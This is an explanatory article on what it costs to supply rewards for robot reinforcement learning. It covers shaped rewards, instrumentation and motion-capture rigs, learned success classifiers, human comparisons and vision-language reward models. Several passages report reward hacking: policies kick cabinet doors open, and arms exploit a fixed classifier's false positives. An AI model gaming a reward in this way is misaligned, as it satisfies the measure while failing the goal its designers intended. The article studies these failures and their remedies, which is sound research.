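# The cost of designing rewards for real-world reinforcement learning, and why hand-written rewards and motion capture are hard to scale

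## What a reward function is and what it takes to supply one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. Robots don't come with a score as video games do, and Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) list this among the difficulties of training robots this way in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review built around their own projects. Somebody has to decide how to score the robot's behaviour, arrange for a computer to calculate the score many times a second, and check whether a robot that maximises it behaves as intended.

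An engineer with a good model of how the robot and its surroundings move can often compute the motions directly, by planning or optimal control. Reinforcement learning suits problems where no such model is available. The algorithm then learns only from its own attempts, and the reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

### A robot and a door

The simulation package robosuite includes a task in which a robot arm must open a door held shut by a spring-loaded latch. Twenty times a second, the controller receives an observation, such as the arm's joint angles and the position of the handle, and sends back an action, which is a command to the arm. Each exchange is a step. After 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time, the simulator resets the arm and the door, and a new attempt begins. Each attempt is an episode. The controller is called the policy, and it maps observations to actions.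 In current work it is usually a neural network. Before training, it produces more or less random motion.

After every step the reward function returns a number. In robosuite's simplest setting the number is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm tries to maximise the total over the episode, called the return, and it usually counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on generating reward functions with language models, writes the quantity as

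$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, and s_t and a_t are the state of the world and the robot's action at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often just below 1. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over everything random, including the starting position and any randomness in the policy.

Discounting gives a higher return for finishing a task sooner, even when the reward has no term for speed. Suppose γ is 0.99. A policy that opens the door at step 200 and leaves it open receives nothing for the first 200 steps and 1 for each of the other 800, for a discounted return of about 13.4. If it opens the door at step 100 instead, five seconds sooner, the return nearly triples to about 36.6.

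*MLREF* argues that the choice of R entirely determines what the policy learns, because R is the only task-specific part of the formula. That is a little too strong, since the training algorithm and the robot's physics also shape the result. But it is right that the designer's goals have to go into R, since in this formula a goal left out of R has no effect on training.

### What the designer wants and what the reward measures

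The intended objective is what the designer wants done. For a household door, that probably means opening it without breaking the handle, denting the frame or alarming anyone nearby. The reward function in the example checks only whether the door is open.

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), a study of simulated robot arms, removed all single-door kitchen-style cabinets from its tasks because a robot could open one by kicking the side of the door, and policies readily learned to do so from a reward for success alone. Whether a kick counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended, which the reward function did not specify. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores highly but plainly fails the intended objective.

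A sparse reward comes only when the task succeeds. Mu and colleagues define it as 1 in a success state and 0 everywhere else. Such a reward is easy to write, and it follows the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how. But it makes learning hard to start. An arm that moves at random has almost no chance of gripping a handle, turning it and pulling, so early episodes almost all return zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for ranking the attempts.

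A dense reward also grades partial progress at every step. In robosuite's dense version, the arm receives up to 0.25 for bringing its hand near the handle, up to another 0.25 for turning the handle, and 1 once the door is open. A random movement in the right direction now raises the score, so the algorithm can build on it. The partial rewards are called shaping terms, and the designer adds them only to guide learning. They can mislead the algorithm, because an arm that held the handle down for a whole episode without pulling the door open would collect nearly 500 points before discounting, half of the highest possible total.

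The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* gives a fuller picture of what a dense reward looks like. In this simulated task a human-like hand with 24 movable joints sits on an arm with 4 more, so each action consists of 28 numbers, and the simulator moves the door to a slightly different place at each reset. The reward at each step is, in compact form,

$$r = -0.1\,d \;-\; 0.1\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{open}})^2 \;-\; 0.00001\,\lVert v \rVert \;+\; b(\theta)$$

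The first term penalises d, the distance in metres from the palm to the handle. The second penalises the gap between the hinge angle θ and the angle of an open door. The third discourages violent motion with a very small penalty on the combined speed of all the joints. The last rewards progress with a bonus of 2 once the hinge has passed 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), 8 past 1.0 radian and 10 past 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees).

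The multipliers in front of the terms are reward weights, which set how much each term counts. Moving the palm from 40 centimetres away to 20 raises the reward by 0.02 per step, while the top bonus is 500 times as large. Someone had to choose three weights, three angles and three bonuses, and none of these nine numbers follows from the instruction "open the door". The sparse version of the same task needs only two numbers, 10 for success and −0.1 otherwise.

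### The reward design problem

If a reward function may legitimately reward things the designer does not want, we can't judge it by how faithfully it describes the goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed a different test, which separates the reward that the learner maximises from "fitness", the measure the designer uses to judge the learner. Their experiments used a simulated creature with states such as hunger and thirst. They trained a learner on each of a range of candidate rewards and kept the reward whose learner accumulated the most fitness. The best reward by this test need not be the fitness measure itself.

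Later work has kept this idea and made it general. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, states the reward design problem as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Under this formula, a reward is good if the policy trained on it does well by the designer's own standard. R is one candidate reward function, and M is the environment, here the robot, the door and the physics that connects them. 𝒜_M is the training procedure in that environment, so 𝒜_M(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F is the designer's standard, applied to that policy. If F is the success rate and the robot opens the door in eight attempts out of ten, F is 0.8. 𝔼 averages F over training runs, because two runs on the same reward can produce different policies.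 The arg max picks a reward with the highest average from ℛ, the set of rewards under consideration, and R* is that reward.

The quality of a reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. A sparse reward for opening the door may match the intended objective closely and still be useless, because the learner makes no progress with it in the time available. A dense reward with odd-looking terms may do better, though with a stronger training algorithm the sparse reward could work better.

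A designer can't tell how good a reward function is just by reading it. *STRIDE* (2025), a paper on walking humanoids, defines the problem so that the designer can learn the value of F only by evaluating a policy. Judging each candidate reward function therefore takes at least one training run.

The formula also assumes that F is already available. Simulated benchmarks usually supply a success rate to use as F. *RDA* (2026) instead uses a score for how well the policy's behaviour matches a text or video instruction. This score captures more of what the designer meant, but it requires a judge. If F ignores how the robot opens the door, the best reward by this definition may still produce a policy that kicks it open.

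### Four costs

Supplying a reward involves measuring the quantities in it, writing its terms, training with it and revising it, and checking the result. How much work each part takes depends heavily on whether the robot is simulated or real.

Measuring the state of a task takes almost no extra work in a simulator. The program behind *Adroit Door* must already store the latch angle, hinge angle and handle position to compute the physics. All three are among the task's 39 observations, so a reward function can read them exactly. On a physical door, sensors have to measure these values. Ibarz and colleagues describe scoring a real task as a perception problem in its own right. For one real door, Chebotar and colleagues (2016), in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, attached an inertial sensor to the handle. Ibarz and colleagues also observe that when a robot learns from camera images, the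 reward must come from images too, which can require a hand-designed vision system and so defeat part of the purpose of learning from images.

A policy needs the reward only during training. A team can therefore train it in simulation, where the door angle is available without a sensor, and then run it on a physical machine that has no sensor on the door. Mu and colleagues call this the more common practice, citing cost and safety.

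Writing a reward function can take a lot of work even in simulation, where there are no sensors to install or calibrate. Mu and colleagues examined the dense reward for opening cabinet doors in ManiSkill, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and it takes more than 100 lines of code. Its terms include the distance from hand to handle, the angle between the gripper and a set of hand-designed grasps, and the speeds of the door, the handle and the robot's joints. Each term has one to four settings, with more than 20 in total. ManiSkill's developers told Mu and colleagues that the reward had taken over a month to craft. That figure is second-hand and covers a single task, and Mu and colleagues were presenting a method meant to replace such rewards, so it should not be read as an average.

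Much of that time goes into the cycle of training a policy, watching what it does and changing the reward. In the experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an automated search normally trained 40 policies to find one reward, most for a million steps each. This takes computing time in a simulator, but on hardware it takes hours of robot time. Ibarz and colleagues found that a real arm could learn a simple task such as opening a door in two to four hours of interaction. At that rate, 40 trainings would occupy the arm for 80 to 160 hours, not counting repairs or the time someone spends closing the door between attempts.

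Reducing one kind of work often increases another. A sparse reward for opening a door needs only one measurement and one condition, but it can require far more training or never work. The robot learns faster with a dense reward because it uses more information, but on a physical robot each additional quantity has to be measured. For example, robosuite's shaping terms would require measuring the distance to the handle and the handle's rotation at all 1,000 steps, in addition to the state of the door.

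Checking a trained policy takes more than counting how often the door opens, because a count doesn't measure force or manner, and watching videos fills the gap only partly. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the paper's authors rated clips of trained policies. On table-top tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task tracked the benchmark's score well, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement). On simulated care tasks such as scratching a patient's itch, the correlation was only 0.36, which the paper attributes to success there depending on contact forces that a video does not show. The two raters also agreed with each other more about completion (0.83) than about whether the robot had moved naturally (0.54). The paper acknowledges that a study with two raters is very small.

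Naturalness matters most for robots and characters that walk. Ibarz and colleagues report that gaits learned without guidance can be jerky or wasteful and usually do not resemble those of animals. Natural movement is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a reward, so researchers turned to motion capture, which records a body's pose over time, and rewarded policies for resembling the recordings.

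## Measuring the reward on a physical robot

A reward function can include a quantity only if something measures it during training. On a physical robot, this rules out some terms that look simple on paper. The door-opening reward in *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) adds a small penalty for contact force to the usual rewards for approaching the handle, turning it and opening the door. The arm's joint angles give the gripper's position, but on a real door, measuring the other quantities would require a camera to locate the handle, angle sensors for the handle and the door, and a force sensor in the wrist or fingers.

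Robots normally carry sensors for their own bodies. Encoders measure the angles of joints or motors, and many legged robots also have an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration. But rewards usually also depend on something outside the body, such as a door, a block or the distance covered. Engineers call the equipment they add to measure such things instrumentation.

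### An inertial sensor on a door handle

For the door experiment in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, Chebotar and colleagues needed only one IMU, on the door handle, to measure success. A person guided the robot's arm by hand to open the door while a computer recorded the IMU's readings, and the readings from the open door became the target. The team calculated the robot's cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, from the IMU's readings and added small penalties for joint speed and motor effort.

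The arm's encoders could not have replaced the IMU, because a gripper can trace the whole opening motion even if its fingers miss the handle. This was a real possibility because the team moved the door 5 cm farther away after recording the demonstration.

However, the IMU reading was the same whether the fingers missed the handle by 1 cm or 30 cm, because the handle stayed still in both cases. Chebotar and colleagues therefore added enough random motion for the arm to touch the handle in at least 10% of its attempts. After two rounds of learning, with ten attempts per round, the arm opened the door half the time, and after three rounds it did so consistently. An earlier algorithm failed on the same task, partly because the cost jumps when the handle starts to move. The sensor measured the outcome well, but it was useful only because a human demonstration had already brought the arm close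 to the handle.

### Motion capture and a walking robot

An optical motion capture system locates markers on a body by combining images from several synchronised cameras. It can measure a reward as well as record movements to imitate.

Haarnoja and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur directly on hardware. With their weights filled in, the reward at each step was

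$$r_t = 1.0\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) - 0.05\,\lvert \ddot{a}_t \rvert - 0.5\,\lvert \phi_t \rvert - 1.0 \sum_{i=1}^{2} \max(-0.3 - q_i,\ 0)$$

Here x is the robot's position along its path, ä is the joint acceleration, φ is the body's sideways tilt, and q₁ and q₂ are the angles of the front legs in radians. The sum penalises the robot for folding its front legs underneath itself, which was a common failure.

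Most of the reward could be measured without extra equipment. The encoders gave the leg angles and the IMU gave the tilt. The computer calculated the acceleration from its last three commands. Only the distance, x_t − x_{t−1}, required motion capture, but it is the only term that can be positive. Without that term, a robot standing still with a level body would get the highest possible score, zero.

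Minitaur's own sensors measure how its motors and body turn, not how far it has travelled. Engineers can estimate the distance from the leg movements, but the estimate goes wrong when a foot slips. They can also add up accelerometer readings, but small errors accumulate, which is known as drift. Haarnoja and colleagues still needed the distance, but they left the robot's heading out of the policy's inputs because its measurement drifted. Their companion report, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adds that the heading was irrelevant to the walking task.

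Drift does more harm than ordinary measurement noise because of the way the distance rewards add up. Before discounting, their total over an episode of T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - x_{t-1}) = x_T - x_0$$

All the positions in between cancel. If a camera error places the robot slightly too far forward at one step, that step's reward rises and the next one falls by the same amount. Errors that build up are more serious. A speed estimate that was 0.1 metres per second too high would add a metre to the robot's measured distance over a ten-second episode, when the trained Minitaur covers only about 3.2 metres at its final speed of 0.32 metres per second.

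Training took about two hours and 400 episodes. The policy's inputs came entirely from sensors on the robot, so it didn't need the cameras after training. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) used the same model of robot, but measured its speed with motion capture, both for the reward and as an input to the controller. That controller needs the cameras, or a replacement for them, whenever the robot walks.

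### Sixteen cameras around a hand

OpenAI built a more elaborate rig for *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a humanoid robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. Training took place in a simulator, so the reward came from there and not from the rig. The simulator calculated how far the block had turned towards its target at each step, added 5 for reaching the target and subtracted 20 for dropping the block. The rig tracked the fingertips and the block on the physical hand, because the policy needed their positions as input and the control program had to detect when to set a new target.

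The team placed 16 motion capture cameras around the hand, about 0.8 metres from the palm. Light-emitting markers blinked codes that the system used to identify each one. The system could take up to 960 readings a second, with an accuracy better than 20 micrometres.

The hand had touch sensors and joint sensors, but the team did not use either as an input to the policy. Each touch sensor measured the pressure of a fluid inside the fingertip. That pressure rises with the force of contact, but it also changes with temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact, and the team judged this too difficult to simulate. The joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate, and even perfect joint angles would not have given the orientation of the block. The team did use the joint sensors for low-level motor control, after fitting a separate calibration curve to each joint and refining the curves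 with motion capture.

The motion capture system sometimes lost a marker briefly, and a finger or the block could hide one from the cameras (occlusion). The team simulated both faults so that the policy would learn to cope with them. In the simulator, a fingertip marker had a probability of 0.2 per second of dropping out for one second, and a marker that came too close to another finger or the block stayed frozen at its last known position.

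According to the paper, tracking objects this way is feasible only in a laboratory, because every object needs markers. The team therefore also tested a version that replaced the block's markers with three ordinary cameras and a neural network that estimated the block's position and orientation. The fingertips kept their markers. The physical hand averaged 18.8 successful rotations in a row with markers on the block and 15.2 with the ordinary cameras. Each average comes from only ten trials, and single trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

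### What the equipment costs

The door, Minitaur and hand papers describe their hardware but give no prices or set-up times, so the cost estimates here come from other papers. *Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)* (2023), a collection of movement data from virtual-reality headsets, puts commercial full-body tracking at between $10,000 and more than $250,000. *SLoMo* (2023), a paper on teaching legged robots to imitate movements in casual videos, similarly gives a range of tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *3-D Markerless Tracking of Human Gait by Geometric Trilateration of Multiple Kinects* (2023) quotes a starting price of $12,000 for a system that analyses how people walk, with installation, calibration and costly training courses extra. All three figures are background remarks in papers that present cheaper sources of movement data, and they concern tracking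 people, so they are only a rough guide to what a robotics laboratory would pay.

The robots themselves can be much cheaper. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives designs for a three-fingered hand that costs $3,500 and takes four hours to build, and for a four-legged robot that costs $4,200 and takes six. Even a $10,000 tracking system would cost more than twice as much as either. Yet the paper's rewards for these robots require more than joint measurements. The reward for turning an object uses the object's angle, and the reward for walking uses the distance from the robot's torso to its goal.

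*Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations through Sensing and Localisation* (Plastropoulos, Avdelidis and Zolotas, 2025) reports the most detailed supplier quotations, for systems to track inspection robots in an aircraft hangar of about 40 by 50 metres. One supplier treated the hangar as an empty volume and proposed 160 motion capture cameras for about £2.5 million. Another designed a system around a single aircraft and proposed 12 cameras for £180,000 to £200,000, with perhaps four more if the wings and fuselage hid too many markers. The quotations differ by a factor of more than twelve for roughly the same job, so a list price per camera would not help much in planning a rig.

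A hangar is far larger than most training areas, but the reasons for the expense also apply to smaller rooms. Every marker must be visible to at least two cameras, and all the cameras must take pictures at the same instant. Someone also has to measure each camera's position and direction precisely. The robot then has to stay within the space the cameras cover while its training depends on them.

Ultra-wideband radio, which locates small transmitters by timing their pulses, was cheaper, at about £49,000 for the hangar. It handles obstructions better than cameras do, but its accuracy is around a centimetre at best. At its final speed Minitaur moves about 6 mm per step, so the error could exceed the distance the reward is meant to measure. The error would affect the total over an episode less, for the reason given earlier. In tests that Plastropoulos and colleagues cite, commercial motion capture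 had an error of under 2 mm for moving markers, though in controlled conditions rather than in a large industrial building.

### Vision programs and simple rules

Ordinary cameras cost much less than a tracking system. The industrial models that Plastropoulos and colleagues surveyed cost £279 to £2,851, plus £208 to £561 for a lens. But someone still has to write or train the program that turns the camera images into a reward.

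Chebotar and colleagues did this for a second task, in which the arm had to stand a bottle upright at a target position. A depth camera and a shape-matching program located the bottle after each attempt, and the cost grew with the squared distance between three points on the bottle and their target positions. After eight rounds of learning, the arm succeeded every time. Locating the bottle was easy because the program had to find only one familiar object, once per attempt. Rewarding the arm's progress at every step would have required tracking the bottle while the gripper partly covered it.

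Some tasks allow a much simpler rule. Ibarz and colleagues describe robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. The computer judged each attempt using the gripper's encoders and a comparison of images with and without the object. If the encoders showed that the fingers couldn't close fully, they were probably holding something. Nobody had to put a marker or sensor on any of the 1,000 or so objects. Seven robots collected training data over a few months. After training on about 500,000 attempts, the policy could pick up new objects 86% of the time, and another 28,000 attempts raised this to 96%.

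The rule worked because the gripper can nearly measure by itself whether a grasp succeeded. It would not work for checking whether a robot had folded a shirt. Rules that compare pixels also depend on the lighting. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off automatically for part of the night, which left some of their data very dark.

Each of these methods fits one task or a narrow family of tasks. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for detecting whether a door has opened. They call this a significant bottleneck because engineers have to repeat the work for every new task. They also object that a fixed vision program does not improve as the robot practises, so its mistakes limit what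 the robot can learn. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) similarly describe many existing solutions as "manual and tedious".

Both groups had reason to stress the drawbacks of instruments because they were presenting an alternative, a success classifier that learns from example images what a completed task looks like. In Zhu and colleagues' own simulation of a robot hand repositioning an object, learning took about 200,000 samples with a reward calculated from the object's true position, compared with about 700,000 with a learned classifier. In both cases, the policy received exact positions as input and started each episode from a reset.

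These robot experiments date from 2016 to 2020. They show why measuring the reward is difficult, but not how laboratories supply rewards to physical robots in 2025 and 2026 or what that costs.

### Training in simulation

As with the simulated doors described earlier, researchers can compute a simulated walking robot's reward without sensors. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) trained a simulated Minitaur with a reward for distance covered, minus a penalty for energy use calculated from each motor's torque and speed. This required no motion capture. The reward in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has nine terms, including penalties for joint torques, joint accelerations and collisions at the knees and shins. Detecting the same collisions on a physical robot would probably require contact sensors along its legs.

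The simulator's exact values can help with training even when the physical robot will never measure them. During training, OpenAI used a second network to predict the policy's future reward, and gave that network the speeds of the joints and the block, which the team could not sense reliably on the real hand. The finished policy ran without the second network, so the real hand did not need to measure these speeds.

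Someone still has to build a simulator that is accurate enough. OpenAI's team calibrated a model of the hand, then randomly varied friction, masses and other properties so that the policy would not depend on any one set of values. They ran the simulations on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each, which produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. The paper doesn't give the price of the computing or the camera rig, so readers can't tell from it which cost more.

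Contact is particularly difficult. The simulator can report exactly when two objects touch and how hard they press, but it computes these values from a simplified model. OpenAI's simulator treated contacts as rigid, although real fingertips deform, and it turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons. A reward for gentle contact would therefore depend on simulated forces that might not match those on the real hand. With markers on the block, the policy managed a median of 50 rotations in simulation, where trials stopped at 50, and a median of 13 on the physical hand. Several differences between the simulator and the hand contributed to that gap, so the effect of contact alone can't be determined from this result.

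Cloth and other deformable objects are harder still. A few numbers can describe the position of a rigid block, but a crumpled cloth can take so many shapes that even with perfect data, an engineer would have to decide what counts as neatly draped. Cloth is also difficult to simulate accurately. Haarnoja and colleagues give deformable objects as a case where learning directly on hardware can be more practical, and Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a physical robot to drape cloth over an object. However, training on hardware means that success again has to be judged in the real world.

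Testing the finished policy also requires a sensor. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) trained a robot to open a door using a reward calculated from camera images instead of a sensor on the door. The researchers still put an IMU on the door to train a second policy for comparison.

A real test may also provide less information than a simulated one. Haarnoja and colleagues pushed their simulated Minitaur sideways for half a second at a time and found that it could recover from forces of up to 220 newtons. They also pushed the physical robot, either backwards for about a second or sideways for about half a second. It recovered in all ten trials, but they did not report how hard they pushed.

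## Judging success from images and human comparisons

Most people can tell from a photograph whether a mug is on a coaster, but few could write a program to check it. A success classifier turns that judgement into a reward. Someone collects images of the finished task, and a neural network learns to distinguish them from other images. The network's output replaces a sensor reading, so the robot needs a camera but nobody has to attach anything to the mug.

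### From example images to a reward

Singh and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to teach a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a free slot on a shelf. They began each task with 80 images of success. The classifier gave every new camera image s a probability p(s) that it showed success, and the reward was

$$r(s) = \log p(s)$$

The logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3 to the reward, as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. An arm that is far from finishing can therefore earn more for slight progress, much as it would with a dense reward. This works only if p changes gradually as the mug nears the coaster, and the outputs of neural networks tend to jump between values near 0 and 1. The team smoothed the output by also training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.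 For example, a blend of 70% success and 30% failure had the label 0.7.

A classifier can also represent goals that are hard to express as a position. Any of the shelf's several free slots was acceptable, so no single target image described the task. For the cloth, the team also tried a reward based only on the gripper's distance from a target position, but the gripper moved straight there without draping the cloth over the box.

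### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

The simplest method trains the classifier once, on images of success and failure, and doesn't update it afterward. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, this method failed every trial of all three real-world tasks.

A classifier is reliable only for images that resemble its training images. A robot learning by trial and error produces many that don't, and a few of those will score highly by mistake, perhaps because the arm hides the mug from the camera. The training algorithm then makes the robot repeat the movements that led to those images. Movements that exploit an error that was rare in tests of the classifier can come to dominate the robot's behaviour, which is a form of reward hacking.

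A classifier's high accuracy before training does little to prevent false rewards. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of failure images, an unsuccessful attempt produces 100 images, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reward is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Real errors cluster because neighbouring images look alike, so fewer attempts would contain a false reward, but training reinforces the ones that do.

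One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, using the robot's own images as examples of failure. Singh and colleagues adapted this idea from an earlier method called variational inverse control with events (VICE). In simplified form, with equal numbers of each kind of image in training, an ideal classifier would give

$$p(s) = \frac{g(s)}{g(s) + b(s)}$$

where g(s) is how common the image is among the examples of success and b(s) is how common it is in the robot's experience. If the robot keeps producing a misleading image that never appears among the examples, p falls towards 0 and the false reward disappears. The robot's real successes also count as failures in this scheme. But they resemble the examples, so an image equally common in both sets still gets 0.5.

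A real success that looks unlike any of the examples also loses its reward, so the examples have to cover the ways in which the task can succeed. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needs around 50,000 examples when it uses camera images. They reduced this number by having the computer show a person one image at fixed intervals during training and ask whether the task was complete. If the person said yes, the computer added the image to the examples of success.

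The team found that asking about the image with the highest p since the last question worked better than asking about the most doubtful image, with p near 0.5. The false acceptances that a policy exploits are all among the high-scoring images, so human answers help most there.

The real robot's success rates over ten trials show that neither remedy was reliable alone:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Human answers only | Robot's images as failures | Both |
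|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from 100%, but the 0% success rates are hard to explain by chance. The team also repeated the comparison five times on each of three simulated tasks. In simulated door opening, the combined method succeeded almost every time, while a sparse reward computed from the true door angle failed in nearly every run. Evidently, a smooth learned reward can be easier to learn from than a correct one that is almost always zero.

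The person answered 25 questions during about 90 minutes of training for the mug, 50 during four hours for the cloth and 75 during three hours for the book. The questions covered at most 0.4% of the robot's steps, but they came every two to five minutes, so the person had to stay nearby. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone also had to reset the scene by hand between attempts.

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the person from training altogether. They spent less than an hour per task collecting 200 images of success, then left a three-fingered robot hand to practise turning a valve or sliding beads along a rod, with no one answering queries or resetting the objects. At regular intervals, a second policy took over. It was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, so it moved the valve or beads and gave the first policy a new starting point. The hand learned to succeed from nearly all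 starting positions after 5 hours on one task and 17 on the other (the paper's captions are inconsistent about which was which).

Without the sensors, nothing measured the valve's angle, so the team could not tell how well the policy was doing while it learned. They saved copies of the policy at intervals and tested them after training, setting the beads by hand to each starting position.

### Classifiers in recent robot systems

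A fixed classifier can work when people keep the robot close to the intended behaviour. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer memory, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. For each task, the reward came from a classifier that detected the finished state.

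To train the classifier, an operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The classifier usually exceeds 95% accuracy on test images, and the team adds more examples if it finds that the classifier has mistaken failure for success or success for failure. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and, for most tasks, watches the robot practise, taking over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. These interventions are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.

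Training took one to two and a half hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. The final policies succeeded in every test, while policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded about 50% of the time on average.

This seems to conflict with the scores of zero that Singh and colleagues reported for a fixed classifier. Luo and colleagues did not test why their classifier stayed reliable, but the demonstrations probably keep the robot near images the classifier has seen, and the operator can interrupt an exploit before the robot learns to repeat it. If so, the reward takes much more work than the five minutes spent on the classifier, because it needs hours of supervision to stay reliable. Each task also needs either a programmed reset movement or a person to reset the scene.

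Later systems still involve much of this labour. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two successors, ConRFT and HAPO, that use reinforcement learning to refine large pretrained robot policies. HAPO uses human interventions to steer the policies away from bad motions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) is designed to make better use of each correction, but it still starts each of its five real tasks with 20 human demonstrations and has a person correct the robot during training.

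### Learning a reward from comparisons

A still image can show that a book is on a shelf, but not that a robot has just done a backflip. A person could score a video of the whole movement, though it is hard to say whether a clumsy half-flip deserves 3 out of 10 or 4. Choosing the better of two clips is easier.

To turn such choices into a reward, a network assigns each clip a number, and training adjusts the numbers to predict the choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

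$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the network's rewards for clips A and B, and the left-hand side is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, that probability is about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. A less likely choice therefore causes a larger correction, which in this case raises B's reward and lowers A's.

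Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, averaging under four seconds each. Writing a reward by hand would mean expressing the take-off, rotation and landing as formulas, then training a policy and revising the formulas. ManiSkill's developers reported that their cabinet-door reward took a month or more, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison of the times.

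The hour also doesn't include the practice the learner needs. Singh and colleagues say the method needs about 1,000 comparisons and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation. At the pace of their mug experiment, ten million steps on a real arm would take about 100 days. They add that comparisons are hard to make early in training, when every clip may be equally bad.

Comparisons are also useful for judging finished policies. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model called HumanScore on 12,000 pairs of clips, most of them five seconds long, in which a simulated humanoid tried to follow a recorded human movement. Watching every pair once would take nearly 17 hours. The six people who compared the clips first checked whether either robot had fallen or failed to finish, then looked for jitter, sliding feet and unnatural movement. All six were doctoral researchers in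 humanoid robotics, so their preferences may not match those of other viewers.

They could also answer that two clips were similar. For those pairs, Liu and colleagues averaged the losses for the two possible choices:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A)$$

When a person judges two examples equally good, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.69, if the model predicts the same reward for both. The loss rises to 0.81 if the predicted rewards differ by 1, so training pulls them together.

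Human judgements can differ greatly from a simple measurement. On fast movements, a controller called TWIST2 had a slightly smaller average joint error than another called SONIC (0.112 against 0.118 radians), yet its HumanScore was 16.9 out of 100 against SONIC's 41.0. Much of that gap may be due to balance, since TWIST2 completed only 40% of the movements and SONIC 82%. Liu and colleagues used the score to evaluate existing controllers, so these results don't show how a policy trained to maximise it would behave.

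### Reward models for many tasks

The classifiers described so far need new examples for every task. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, might avoid this. It could score a video of the robot's attempt against an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" without any training on drawers.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 examples, each a robot video paired with an instruction. The models scored the robot's progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and a person had checked the correct score for every example. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

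Lee and colleagues then trained their own models, the larger of which reduced the average error to 0.67. Their main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because collections of robot videos are mostly successful demonstrations. They made failures from successes by cutting videos short, before the task was complete, and by pairing videos with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Together with human-scored attempts from another collection, this gave about 45,000 training examples. Negative examples mattered here too. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

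The team also used the larger model to train a real arm, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
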